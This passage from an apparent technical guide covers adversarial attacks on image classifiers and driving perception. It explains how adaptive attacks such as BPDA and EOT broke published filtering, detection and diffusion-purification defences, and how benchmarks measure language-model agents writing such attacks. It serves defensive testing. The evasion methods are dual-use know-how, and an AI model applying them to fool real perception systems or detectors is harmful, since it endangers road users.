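According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers in 2017 included an adaptive attack, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected 13 defences from three leading conferences and broke all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of the same model with no defence. They offered their results to the 13 teams behind the defences, and 12 replied and confirmed them.

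Most of the 13 teams had tried adaptive attacks, but at least three had not, according to the case studies. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without redesigning it for the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and concluded that the problem was how people tested defences rather than the tools they had.

They chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they fixed the list before they knew the results, so they didn't select for failure. Twelve of the defences protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition. The exact figures therefore don't apply to driving systems, but the testing mistakes could occur in any field.

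### Two defences that passed their authors' tests

Xiao and colleagues designed k-Winners-Take-All to destroy the gradient. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of the network, for example the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps. When Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss for changes of up to 0.1% of the input, they found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, so a gradient describes only the stretch where it is computed.

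Xiao and colleagues knew that an attacker might not use the gradient, so they also ran transfer attacks. Their main mistake was to consider these the strongest black-box attacks. Even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute the 50% robust accuracy that Xiao and colleagues reported for the version with adversarial training. Nobody had tried an attack that queries the defended model itself. The gradient attacks had also run for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts.

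Tramèr and colleagues measured the slope over a wider area. A staircase is flat at almost every point, but comparing its height several steps down and several steps up shows which way it climbs. In each of the attack's 100 iterations, they estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 randomly altered copies. The attack reduced accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%. A network of the same type with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%.

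The Odds are Odd, by Roth and colleagues, describes a detector meant to identify and reject adversarial images. It assumes that random noise disturbs adversarial images more than it disturbs ordinary ones. The detector adds noise to an image, measures how much the winning class's lead over each of the other classes shrinks, and rejects the image if the lead shrinks by more than a threshold.

Suppose the detector flags an image when noise shrinks the top class's lead by more than 3. On an ordinary image, noise might reduce the lead from 8 to 7, so the image passes. PGD drives the loss as high as it can and produces an extremely confident wrong answer, with a lead of perhaps 30 that noise reduces to 12. An attack that looks for the smallest successful change stops just past the boundary between two classes, where the wrong answer is fragile and noise turns its lead of 0.1 into a deficit of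 5. Both drops exceed 3, so the detector catches both attacks.

Roth and colleagues tested both kinds of attack. They also combined PGD with EOT, the right technique against a defence that uses random noise, and the attack still rarely succeeded. EOT makes the wrong answer more stable under noise, but PGD still pushes the confidence far above normal. Roth and colleagues reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

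They overlooked the attacker's objective. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image from another class and altered the image under attack until its class scores matched those of the ordinary image. The classifier got every altered image wrong, and the detector caught only 17% of them. A slower version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues added EOT to the new objective, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some ordinary images by mistake.

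Any in-vehicle monitor that flags abnormal confidence has the same weakness. Attackers who know which statistic it checks can aim for a normal value.

### AutoAttack as a common standard

A weak test can result from a poor choice of step size or too few steps, and each team used to make these choices for itself. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, removed the choice. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with the same settings for every model:

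- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and uses the ordinary training loss.
- APGD-DLR is the same method with a loss that doesn't change when a network multiplies all its scores by a constant, which avoids some numerical problems.
- FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the class.
- Square Attack needs no gradient. It tries random changes to square regions and keeps those that help.

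AutoAttack runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as correctly classified only if all four fail. Using several attacks helps because a defence that stops one completely may not affect another. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare models. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 models in 2022 and listed the best known accuracy for each next to the AutoAttack figure.

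The second figure is necessary because AutoAttack isn't tailored to the defence being tested. It was run on four of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and it only partly broke two that they broke completely. It also can't be run directly on a defence that rejects suspicious images. AutoAttack is designed for classifiers and for perturbations limited by a norm, so a team testing an object detector against stickers would have to write its own attack for the detector's boxes and for physical limits on the perturbation.

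Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed in 2024, shows how large the gap can be. The defence feeds one network several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, then collects class scores from several of the network's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score, then subtracts the highest remaining score for each class, and then takes the third-highest value for each class. This is meant to stop one very confident layer from deciding the result.

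The defence was worth taking seriously because it did well against AutoAttack and kept high clean accuracy without adversarial training. Attacks with an unlimited budget also produced recognisable pictures. For example, pushing a blank image towards "cat" gave it cat-like features. Earlier researchers had seen this effect mainly in robust models.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code and attacked it with a perturbation budget of 8/255 (*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*). In the table, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and each PGD row adds to the attack in the row above.

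| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + built on a copy that averages scores instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more averaging, tuned steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Worst case over this attack and a second adaptive one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

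The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while building the attack. The resulting adversarial images also fooled the complete defence, so CrossMax had been hiding the gradient rather than making the network robust. The recognisable pictures were poor evidence of robustness. The figures come from 100 test images and could be off by several percentage points, but that error is small compared with the difference between 61.8% and 10.9%.

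### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a test has missed adversarial examples. The case studies by Tramèr and colleagues add a sixth, listed last here.

- *Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.* A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so this should never happen. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a model protected by image compression kept 79% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 49% under black-box PGD. A form of BPDA then reduced it to 1%.
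- *One step beats many steps.* The attack with many steps has probably got stuck.
- *Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.* An attacker who may change anything can replace the image with a different one. One of the 13 defences kept nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, enough to turn any picture grey. Its authors cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against hidden gradients. At the ordinary budget of 0.031, where they had reported 57%, Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy to under 5%.
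- *A larger budget doesn't increase the attack's success.* Every change allowed under the smaller budget is also allowed under the larger one, so success should rise.
- *Random changes succeed where gradient attacks fail.* A gradient attack should find adversarial examples more easily than blind guessing does.
- *An adaptive attack does little better than one that ignores the defence.* Pang and colleagues proposed a defence that blends each image with random others. They reported 63% accuracy against an attack that ignored the blending and about 57% against one meant to account for it. A properly adapted attack brought accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same model without the blending.

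Random attacks can also expose an unreliable model. When Tramèr and colleagues tried random changes on one randomised classifier of handwritten digits, accuracy dropped below 50% after a few thousand attempts. The classifier misread even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker could resubmit the same image until the classifier got it wrong. A camera gives a model repeated chances to make a mistake even without an attacker. At 30 frames a second, a 5% error rate means an average of 1.5 misread frames every second.

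A test can be inadequate without showing any of these signs. The Odds are Odd, by Roth and colleagues, showed no obvious one, partly because it reported so few figures. A defender who receives only one accuracy figure from a supplier should ask for accuracy at several budgets and separate results for each attack.

### A test procedure

The following procedure combines advice from Athalye, Tramèr, Zhang and their colleagues. It works best if the testers didn't build the defence and have a reason to break it.

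1. Write a claim that someone could refute. It should give the accuracy, the test data, the budget and what the attacker knows. For example: "90% accuracy on this test set against any change with an L-infinity norm of up to 0.031, when the attacker has the weights." For a physical attack, state the budget in physical units.

2. Finish the defence, then give the testers its code and weights. If the developers change the defence in response to the results, the testers need to design a new attack. Otherwise the developers have only fitted the defence to the old one.

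3. Test the attack itself. With an unlimited budget, it should reduce accuracy to zero. Zhang and colleagues also recommend a check by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which the tester retrains the model's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that misses these is too weak. The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere passed this check only 60% of the time.

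4. Run AutoAttack, or an equivalent for the system in question, as a baseline. Add attacks that work in a different way, including some that only query the model. Several variants of PGD count as roughly one attack, because they tend to fail together.

5. Take the defence apart. Attack the model with each component removed to find out which one blocks the attack. Then replace that component with BPDA, average over its randomness with EOT or avoid it with a change of variable. Keep the attack as simple as possible, since it is easier to see why a simple attack has failed.

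6. Check that the attack's loss rises only when the attack gets closer to success. One of the 13 defences used a separate detector for each class, and an attacker needed to fool only the detector for the class the model had chosen. Its authors' attack spent part of its budget on fooling the others. With a loss aimed at one class at a time, Tramèr and colleagues reduced robust accuracy from 30% to 11%.

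7. Increase the number of steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. The authors of a defence called Ensemble Diversity stopped after 10 steps of PGD and reported 48.4%. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%. With 50 steps it was 20%, with 250 steps 10%, and with three attempts per image 7%. A different type of attack, repeated a few times, reduced it to 0%.

8. Count an image as robust only if it survives every attack. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 6 out of ten, and another fools images 5 to 9. Separately, they leave 40% and 50% accuracy. Together they leave 10%, and this is the figure to report.

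9. Save the adversarial images and check them with a separate program. It should confirm that each change is within the budget and that the image fools the original defence, not a modified copy.

The last step guards against a mistake that Zhang and some of his colleagues made in the first version of their report on Ensemble Everything Everywhere. They ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's change from the previous attack's output, so the total change could be ten times the permitted budget. Fort, who helped develop the defence, found the mistake, and the figures in the table above come from the corrected version.

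No procedure can rule out a stronger attack, so testers have to decide when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues stopped at 37% accuracy for one version of the defence with separate detectors. That is a reasonable estimate because both the defence and their attack were simple, nothing suggested a hidden gradient, and doubling the number of steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

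### Whether AI agents can do the testing

Designing an adaptive attack takes expertise that many driving companies may lack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents built on large language models can design such attacks. Each agent receives a defence's code and a set of images, and must write a program that alters the images within the allowed limit. An earlier version of the paper counts a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half its accuracy on unaltered images.

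The benchmark combines 24 exercises from a Google course, which are published defences rewritten to be easy to analyse, with real research code, of which the earlier version had 51 implementations. In the version published at ICML 2025, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. A high score on the exercises didn't guarantee a high score on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises but 13% of the real defences, and Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises but 30% of the real defences.

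In the earlier version, Carlini and colleagues recorded where the agents got stuck. The best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form. It obtained gradients for 22, carried out a successful one-step attack on 13 and broke 11. When a gradient existed but pointed in a useless direction, the agent never found the correct fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't contain. A company with old or poorly documented code could therefore get a good result even if its defence is weak.

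The 37% is hard to interpret because nobody knows the maximum. Some defences in the benchmark may be robust enough that no attack would halve their accuracy. For example, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept just over half its clean accuracy under 20-step PGD. The models are also old by the standards of the field, and there seem to be no published scores for newer ones.

Work on language models suggests that AI agents have become better attackers. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and the paper proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum test for any defence. Language-model defences have also failed in the way image defences did. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) broke 12 recent defences, most of which had been published with attack success rates near zero.

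Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that no automated tool could test defences comprehensively, and the agents' record on real code in 2025 was consistent with that. But an agent's attempt cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence in the earlier version of AutoAdvExBench. If an agent breaks a defence and the saved images pass the final check, the developers learn within days that the defence doesn't work. If the agent fails, they still need people to try to break the defence.

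## Filtering the input, and why smoothing is not enough

Input smoothing filters each image before the model receives it, to remove the attacker's change and keep the scene. It is popular because developers can add a filter to a finished model without retraining it. (Randomised smoothing is a different method, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and gives a provable bound.) Filters stop many attacks designed for the unfiltered model, but they do much worse against attacks designed to pass through them.

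### What each filter removes

An attack that computes a separate change for each pixel often produces a pattern that varies sharply from one pixel to the next. Brightness varies more gradually across most of a photograph, and filters rely on this difference.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, giving nearer pixels more weight. If an attack raises or lowers each pixel value by ε in a random-looking pattern, the changes partly cancel in the average, and a light 3 × 3 blur shrinks the typical change to about 0.4ε.

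Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value in a window around it. If the window holds 100, 102, 255, 101 and 99, the median is 101 and the outlier disappears. The filter works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, and it keeps edges sharper than blurring does. It does not remove a change that covers more than half the window.

Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. If brightness is evenly spread, an increase of 8 disappears in about 78% of pixels, but in the other 22% it crosses a rounding boundary and becomes an increase of 36. The method works best when most pixels lie far from a boundary, as in images of handwritten digits, where nearly all pixels are black or white. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) points out that with 1 bit, a change of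 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes no difference to a pixel that starts below 0.20 or above 0.80.

JPEG compression represents each 8 × 8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. If the rounding step for a fine pattern is 50 and an attack raises its strength from 0 to 20, rounding returns it to 0. Larger changes are harder to remove. In a test by Kurakin and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, very heavy compression undid at most 30% of successful single-step attacks with a budget of 16.

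Total-variation minimisation rebuilds the image. Total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a row at 100, 104, 98, 103 and 100 has a total variation of 4 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 18, and a flat row has 0. In the version that Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested, the software keeps a random half of the pixels and looks for the image z that minimises

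‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖ + λ TV(z).

Here M is 1 at the kept pixels and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and λ sets how much smoothness counts. The first term holds z close to the kept pixels, and the second smooths out small variations between neighbouring pixels. An edge from 60 to 200 is a total change of 140 whether it is sharp or gradual, so softening it does not reduce the penalty. But the software must solve a new minimisation problem for every image, which slows the model down, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes.

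Xu and colleagues tested several filters against an attacker who doesn't know about them. They attacked ordinary networks with eleven methods on CIFAR-10 and nine on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then filtered the altered images. Non-local means, in the last row, smooths an image by averaging similar patches from a wider area.

| Filter | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | ImageNet, attacked | ImageNet, clean |
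|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 94.8% | 2.8% | 69.7% |
| 5 bits | 20.6% | 94.6% | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| 4 bits | 44.8% | 93.1% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| Median, 2 × 2 | 77.3% | 89.3% | 68.1% | 65.4% |
| Non-local means | 53.0% | 91.2% | 57.1% | 65.4% |

The median filter recovered the most images but lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5.5 percentage points. Results varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. With the median filter, the CIFAR-10 network classified 87% of images correctly after an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, but only 38% after the cruder fast gradient sign method. As with Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector, a change that only just succeeds is the easiest to disrupt.

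### A filter with three weights

A small example shows what an attacker gains by knowing the filter. Take one row of pixels and the filter (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which adds half of each pixel to a quarter of each neighbour. Suppose the attack changes the row by +ε, −ε, +ε, −ε and so on. At a pixel with a change of +ε, the filtered change is

(1/4)(−ε) + (1/2)(+ε) + (1/4)(−ε) = 0.

The filter erases this attack. If the attacker adds ε to every pixel instead, the filtered change is ε/4 + ε/2 + ε/4 = ε, so the attack passes through unchanged. Patterns between these two extremes are weakened. A wave that repeats every four pixels keeps half its amplitude, and one that repeats every eight pixels keeps 85%.

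For a linear model, the attacker can work out the best change exactly. Write the filter as a matrix K, so that the filtered image is Kx and the model's score is w · Kx. A change δ shifts the score by

w · Kδ = (Kᵀw) · δ,

where Kᵀ is the transpose of K, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged. The filter and the model together are just another linear model, with weights Kᵀw. The best attack within the budget is therefore ε sign(Kᵀw) instead of ε sign(w). It shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values in Kᵀw.

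Suppose the weights alternate between +0.03 and −0.01 over 10,000 pixels, and ε is 0.03. Without a filter, the best attack shifts the score by 0.03 × (5,000 × 0.03 + 5,000 × 0.01) = 6.0. This attack alternates between +0.03 and −0.03, so the filter reduces its effect to zero. A tester who tried only this attack would conclude that the defence is perfect.

Away from the ends of the row, however, every entry of Kᵀw is 0.01. For a pixel with weight +0.03, for example, the entry is 0.03/2 − 0.01/4 − 0.01/4 = 0.01. An attacker who knows this adds 0.03 to every pixel and shifts the score by 0.03 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 3.0, the same shift that reversed the decision in the earlier pedestrian example.

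The filter has still halved the strongest attack. In a linear model, a filter with positive weights that add up to 1 can't make the strongest attack any stronger, and usually makes it weaker. But the filter smooths the scene as well as the attack, so it also erases any real detail that alternates from pixel to pixel.

### Detail lost at a distance

A stroke 5 centimetres wide in a digit on a sign is one pixel across at 50 metres with the camera from the earlier sign example. If the stroke has a brightness of 60 and the background 200, the three-weight filter raises the stroke to 130, which reduces its contrast with the background from 140 to 70. Where strokes and gaps alternate every pixel, every value becomes 130 and the pattern disappears. At 10 metres, the same stroke is five pixels wide and the filter only softens its edges.

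A 3 × 3 median filter does more damage to thin objects. A window centred on a vertical line one pixel wide contains three pixels of line and six of background, so the filter removes the line. A pedestrian's leg 15 centimetres wide covers 1.5 pixels at 100 metres, and parts of it could vanish.

A wider filter blocks more of the attacker's patterns, but it also starts erasing objects at shorter distances. Doubling its width roughly halves the maximum distance at which an object of a given size survives. A sticker 20 centimetres wide covers 20 pixels at 10 metres, so neither of these small filters would do much to it.

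The clean accuracies in the table above probably understate how much a filter would harm detection in driving, because objects in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet usually fill much of the picture. A team considering a filter should measure detection separately for small and distant objects. An average over all objects could hide the fact that the vehicle now recognises signs 15 metres later.

### Attacks that go through the filter

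Real networks aren't linear, but attackers can still include the filter in the calculation. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) did this for two of the filters. It treated the median filter as part of the model and ran an ordinary attack on the combination. On CIFAR-10, with a 2 × 2 filter, the attack found an adversarial example for every image tried. The average L2 norm of the change was 0.205, compared with 0.214 without a filter, so the filter hadn't made the attacker's task any harder. On handwritten digits, a 5 × 5 median filter made the task easier, reducing the average change from 1.38 to 0.61.

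Bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values, and rounding has no useful gradient for an attack to follow. He and colleagues therefore checked after each step whether the rounded image fooled the network, and restarted the attack from several random points. The attack again succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. With 3 bits, the average change rose to 0.945, more than four times the unfiltered figure, though they still judged it imperceptible. Bit-depth reduction therefore gave some protection against this attack, while median filtering gave none, even though median filtering works better against attackers who ignore the filter.

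Guo and colleagues had foreseen part of this. They expected median filtering to be weak because an attacker can compute gradients through it, so they looked for transformations that are random and have no usable gradient. They favoured total-variation minimisation and image quilting, which replaces each part of the image with a similar 5 × 5 patch from a database of a million patches of clean photographs.

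In all their ImageNet tests, the attacker didn't know that a transformation was in use. A network retrained on quilted images withstood 80 to 90% of attacks built on an ordinary network. When they built the attacks on the retrained networks themselves, the networks still classified up to 50% of images correctly with the better transformations, but did poorly with bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression.

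Athalye and colleagues gave the attacker that knowledge. They used EOT against random cropping, BPDA with the identity function against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and both techniques together against total-variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest defences had kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues considered, a change whose L2 norm is 1% of the image's. At that budget, the new attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and every time produced the wrong class the attacker wanted, out of 1,000 classes.

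Athalye and colleagues add the caveat, based on correspondence with Guo and colleagues, that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who doesn't know the exact quilting process. A defender who relies on this must keep the process secret for the life of the vehicle, but anyone who buys the vehicle can reverse-engineer its software.

### Comparing predictions before and after filtering

Xu and colleagues didn't recommend a filter as a defence by itself, since an attacker can exploit the filter. Against a 1-bit filter, for example, an attacker can draw any black-and-white picture using pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51. People see plain grey, but the filter turns it into the attacker's picture.

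Feature squeezing uses filters to detect attacks. The system classifies the original image and one or more filtered copies, then scores each copy by adding up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. Scores range from 0 to 2. Suppose the network gives the original image a 90% probability of "speed limit" and 10% of "stop", but gives a filtered copy 20% and 80%. The score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If the largest score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image.

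Xu and colleagues chose thresholds to reject no more than 5% of ordinary images in the training data. On new data, the best combinations of filters detected 98% of successful attacks on handwritten digits, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, but they also rejected 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3% of ordinary images, respectively. At 30 frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 8.3% would reject an average of 2.5 ordinary frames every second. A vehicle can't brake each time, so its designers would have to decide how it should respond to an alarm. The CIFAR-10 detector also caught only 21% of successful adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method, the simplest attack.

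An attacker can defeat the comparison by making the network equally wrong about both versions. Sharma and Chen (2018) showed in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* that the attacker doesn't need to know the filters. They used standard attacks but required a larger margin between the wrong class's score and the others. For one attack on CIFAR-10, raising the margin setting from 10 to 30, 50 and 70 increased the share of images that fooled the network and passed the detector from 32% to 78%, 96% and 100%. The average L2 norm of the change to the image grew tenfold, from 0.27 to 2.83. An iterative version of the fast gradient sign method also succeeded on all 100 test images, with a largest pixel change of about 18 on the scale from 0 to 255. That is more than twice the usual budget of 8, although Sharma and Chen describe the distortion as minimal.

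Attacks designed to evade the detector gave mixed results. Warren He and colleagues built one that penalizes disagreement between the predictions, and reported 100% success against an early version of the detector. Xu and colleagues reran the attack against their final detector for handwritten digits, which had a much lower threshold, and it succeeded on 68% of images. When they limited the change to 0.3 per pixel, success dropped to 1%.

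That 1% is weak evidence of robustness. The attack was designed to keep the total change small, and an attack designed for a limit on the change to each pixel might do much better. Handwritten digits are also the easiest case for a 1-bit filter, and Xu and colleagues didn't test their final colour detectors in this way.

Varying the filter's cut-off at random reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 17% when the size of the change to the image was not limited. An attacker who averaged over this randomness by aiming at three cut-offs at once raised the rate to 46.5%, though many of the altered images became unrecognisable.

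### Purification with diffusion models

Unlike a fixed filter, which applies the same rule to every image, a purifier is a trained model meant to replace the attacked image with a similar one that looks natural. PixelDefend, an early example, searched within the perturbation budget for the image to which its model assigned the highest probability. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46%, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9% with BPDA. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

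Athalye and colleagues found a more general problem when they attacked another purifier, Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one its generator can produce. Some of the generator's own outputs are adversarial examples, and even a perfect version of the defence would leave those unchanged. In practice the replacement was imperfect, and their attack on the complete defence succeeded only 45% of the time.

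Diffusion models are much better at modelling natural images. They learn to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. Nie and colleagues used one as a purifier in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), and called the method DiffPure. It has two stages:

1. Add noise: replace the image x with √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, where n is random noise and a is a number between 0 and 1.
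2. Run the diffusion model's denoising steps from that point back to a clean image, then classify the result.

Choosing a involves a trade-off, because too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much destroys the details that identify the object. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.9. The usual attack budget of 8/255 then becomes 0.063, which the first stage shrinks to 0.060. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times that.

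The noise still doesn't hide the attack, because random noise largely cancels across many pixels. Over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the attack's L2 norm can reach 3.3, ten times the typical noise in any one direction. So traces of the attack remain after the first stage, and the defence depends on the denoising steps to remove them.

DiffPure's first results were impressive. One CIFAR-10 network with DiffPure had about 89% accuracy on clean images and kept about 71% under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. Nie and colleagues tried to make the attack adaptive by estimating gradients through the whole purification process, using a memory-saving but approximate method.

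In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim attacked the same kind of network using PGD with EOT and better gradients, taken from a shortened version of the purification process, and accuracy fell to about 47%. Kang, Song and Li's *DiffAttack* (2023) also reduced the robust accuracy of diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. At 47%, DiffPure does about as well as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD and needs no purifier.

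Even 47% may be too high for a camera. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu argue in *DiffBreak* (2025) that earlier tests used faulty gradients and scored each image on a single random purification. With a camera, the attacker gets a new attempt in every frame. They also argue that the attack can steer the diffusion model into producing an image the classifier misclassifies. Athalye and colleagues had found the same weakness in Defense-GAN.

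Purification is also slow because the diffusion model runs many times for each image. Nie and colleagues reported roughly ten seconds per CIFAR-10 image on one data-centre graphics processor. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in that time. Methods that use fewer denoising steps would be faster, but each one changes the defence, so it needs its own adaptive test.

### A comparison of defences on driving tasks

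Most of these results come from image classifiers. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared filtering, purification and adversarial training on two driving tasks. The first was detecting stop signs with YOLOv8. The second was estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead in recorded video, using the camera model from OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system made by Comma.ai.

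The attacks on the distance task were random noise, the fast gradient sign method, Auto-PGD (the self-adjusting form of PGD in AutoAttack) and CAP-Attack, which updates its pattern from frame to frame. They changed only the part of each frame that showed the vehicle ahead. The sign tests used RP2, a method for designing physical changes to signs, instead of CAP-Attack, and some also included the black-box attack SimBA.

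The table gives selected results. Distance errors are averages in metres, and a negative error means the model underestimated the distance to the vehicle. The sign score is average precision, which reflects both missed signs and false detections. A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 50%. Randomisation means random resizing, padding or added noise. DiffPIR is a diffusion method for restoring images, related to but distinct from DiffPure.

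| Defence | Auto-PGD, 0–20 m | Auto-PGD, 60–80 m | Random noise, 60–80 m | Sign score, fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.5 | 0.1 | 72.7% |
| Median filter | 25.6 | 2.2 | −1.9 | 85.5% |
| Randomisation | 5.0 | −21.3 | −24.2 | 75.6% |
| DiffPIR | 5.0 | −3.8 | −5.3 | 97.8% |
| Training on mixed attacks | 5.8 | 1.5 | −43.0 | 88.6% |

Without a defence, Auto-PGD made a vehicle within 20 metres appear 34.5 metres farther away on average, which could delay braking. The median filter removed only about a quarter of that error, and it reduced the error from the fast gradient sign method only from 18.3 to 17.6 metres. Chen and colleagues therefore overstate the filter's benefit when they say it reduced the errors from both attacks by more than 10 metres. Bit-depth reduction slightly increased the error from the fast gradient sign method, from 18.3 to 19.5 metres.

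Randomisation and DiffPIR corrected most of the error at close range but introduced new errors farther away. With randomisation, the model underestimated the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres ahead by more than 20 metres on average, even when the only disturbance was noise that had barely affected the undefended model. This could cause unnecessary braking. Because positive and negative errors cancel in these averages, an average near zero doesn't prove that individual estimates were accurate.

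The error of −43.0 metres after adversarial training is strange, because the same model's average error at that distance was under 2 metres for each of the three stronger attacks. Chen and colleagues suggest that training improved performance at close range but worsened it at longer distances. That wouldn't explain why only random noise caused the failure, so a few extreme frames or a misprint seem just as likely.

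Chen and colleagues appear not to have used adaptive attacks. They describe attacking the original models and then applying the defences to the altered images, but they don't describe any attack that computes gradients through a filter or through DiffPIR. They also seem to have tested the retrained models on images from the same attacked collection, which makes that a transfer test. The results therefore show which defences repair existing adversarial images, but not which work best against an attacker who knows the defence.

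The results for the undefended sign detector also show two warning signs from the previous section, because Auto-PGD did less damage than either the single-step method or random noise. The detector scored 95.1% under Auto-PGD, 72.7% under the single-step method and 70.5% under random noise. Either the budgets differed considerably or Auto-PGD wasn't working properly against the detector.

The timing results don't depend on how strong the attacks were. Filters took about 20 milliseconds per frame, or 60% of the time between frames at 30 frames a second. DiffPIR took one to two seconds, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h covers 14 to 28 metres. Chen and colleagues call this delay unacceptable. Adversarial training added no processing time once the model was in use, and they concluded it was a straightforward and effective defence. Their speed measurements support choosing adversarial training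 better than their robustness figures do.

### Where filtering still helps

Filters are good at removing the disturbances they were designed for. In the stop-sign tests, random noise reduced the detector's score to 70.5%, and median filtering raised it to 94.6%. Rain, dim light and cheap sensors produce noise without any attacker, so a filter may be worth having for that reason alone, provided the detector still finds small and distant objects.

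A filter can also stop someone who reuses a published adversarial image or an attack built for another system. But a defender shouldn't rely on keeping the filter secret, because an attacker who makes a stronger change to the image may get past the filter without knowing it exists, as Sharma and Chen showed.

Engineers can compare predictions before and after filtering to help them choose which recordings to inspect after a drive. A false alarm then takes up a few minutes of someone's time instead of making the car stop suddenly. A recording that raises no alarm may still contain an attack, because a careful attacker can make the predictions agree.

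If a vehicle uses a filter, developers should train the model on filtered images. Guo and colleagues found that this greatly improved accuracy on transformed images. Testers should treat the filter and the model as one system and compute every attack through both. The same applies to noise reduction and compression already built into the camera.

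## Training the model on attacks

In adversarial training, developers attack the model throughout its training and adjust its weights so that it classifies the altered images correctly. The finished model needs no filter, so it avoids the delay and the blurring of distant objects that filtering causes. But training takes several times as much computation, and accuracy on unaltered images usually falls.

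### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has altered each image as harmfully as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem from the formal definition. The developer minimises what the attacker maximises, so researchers call this a min-max problem. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a large network, and developers usually approximate it with PGD. A training step then runs as follows:

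1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

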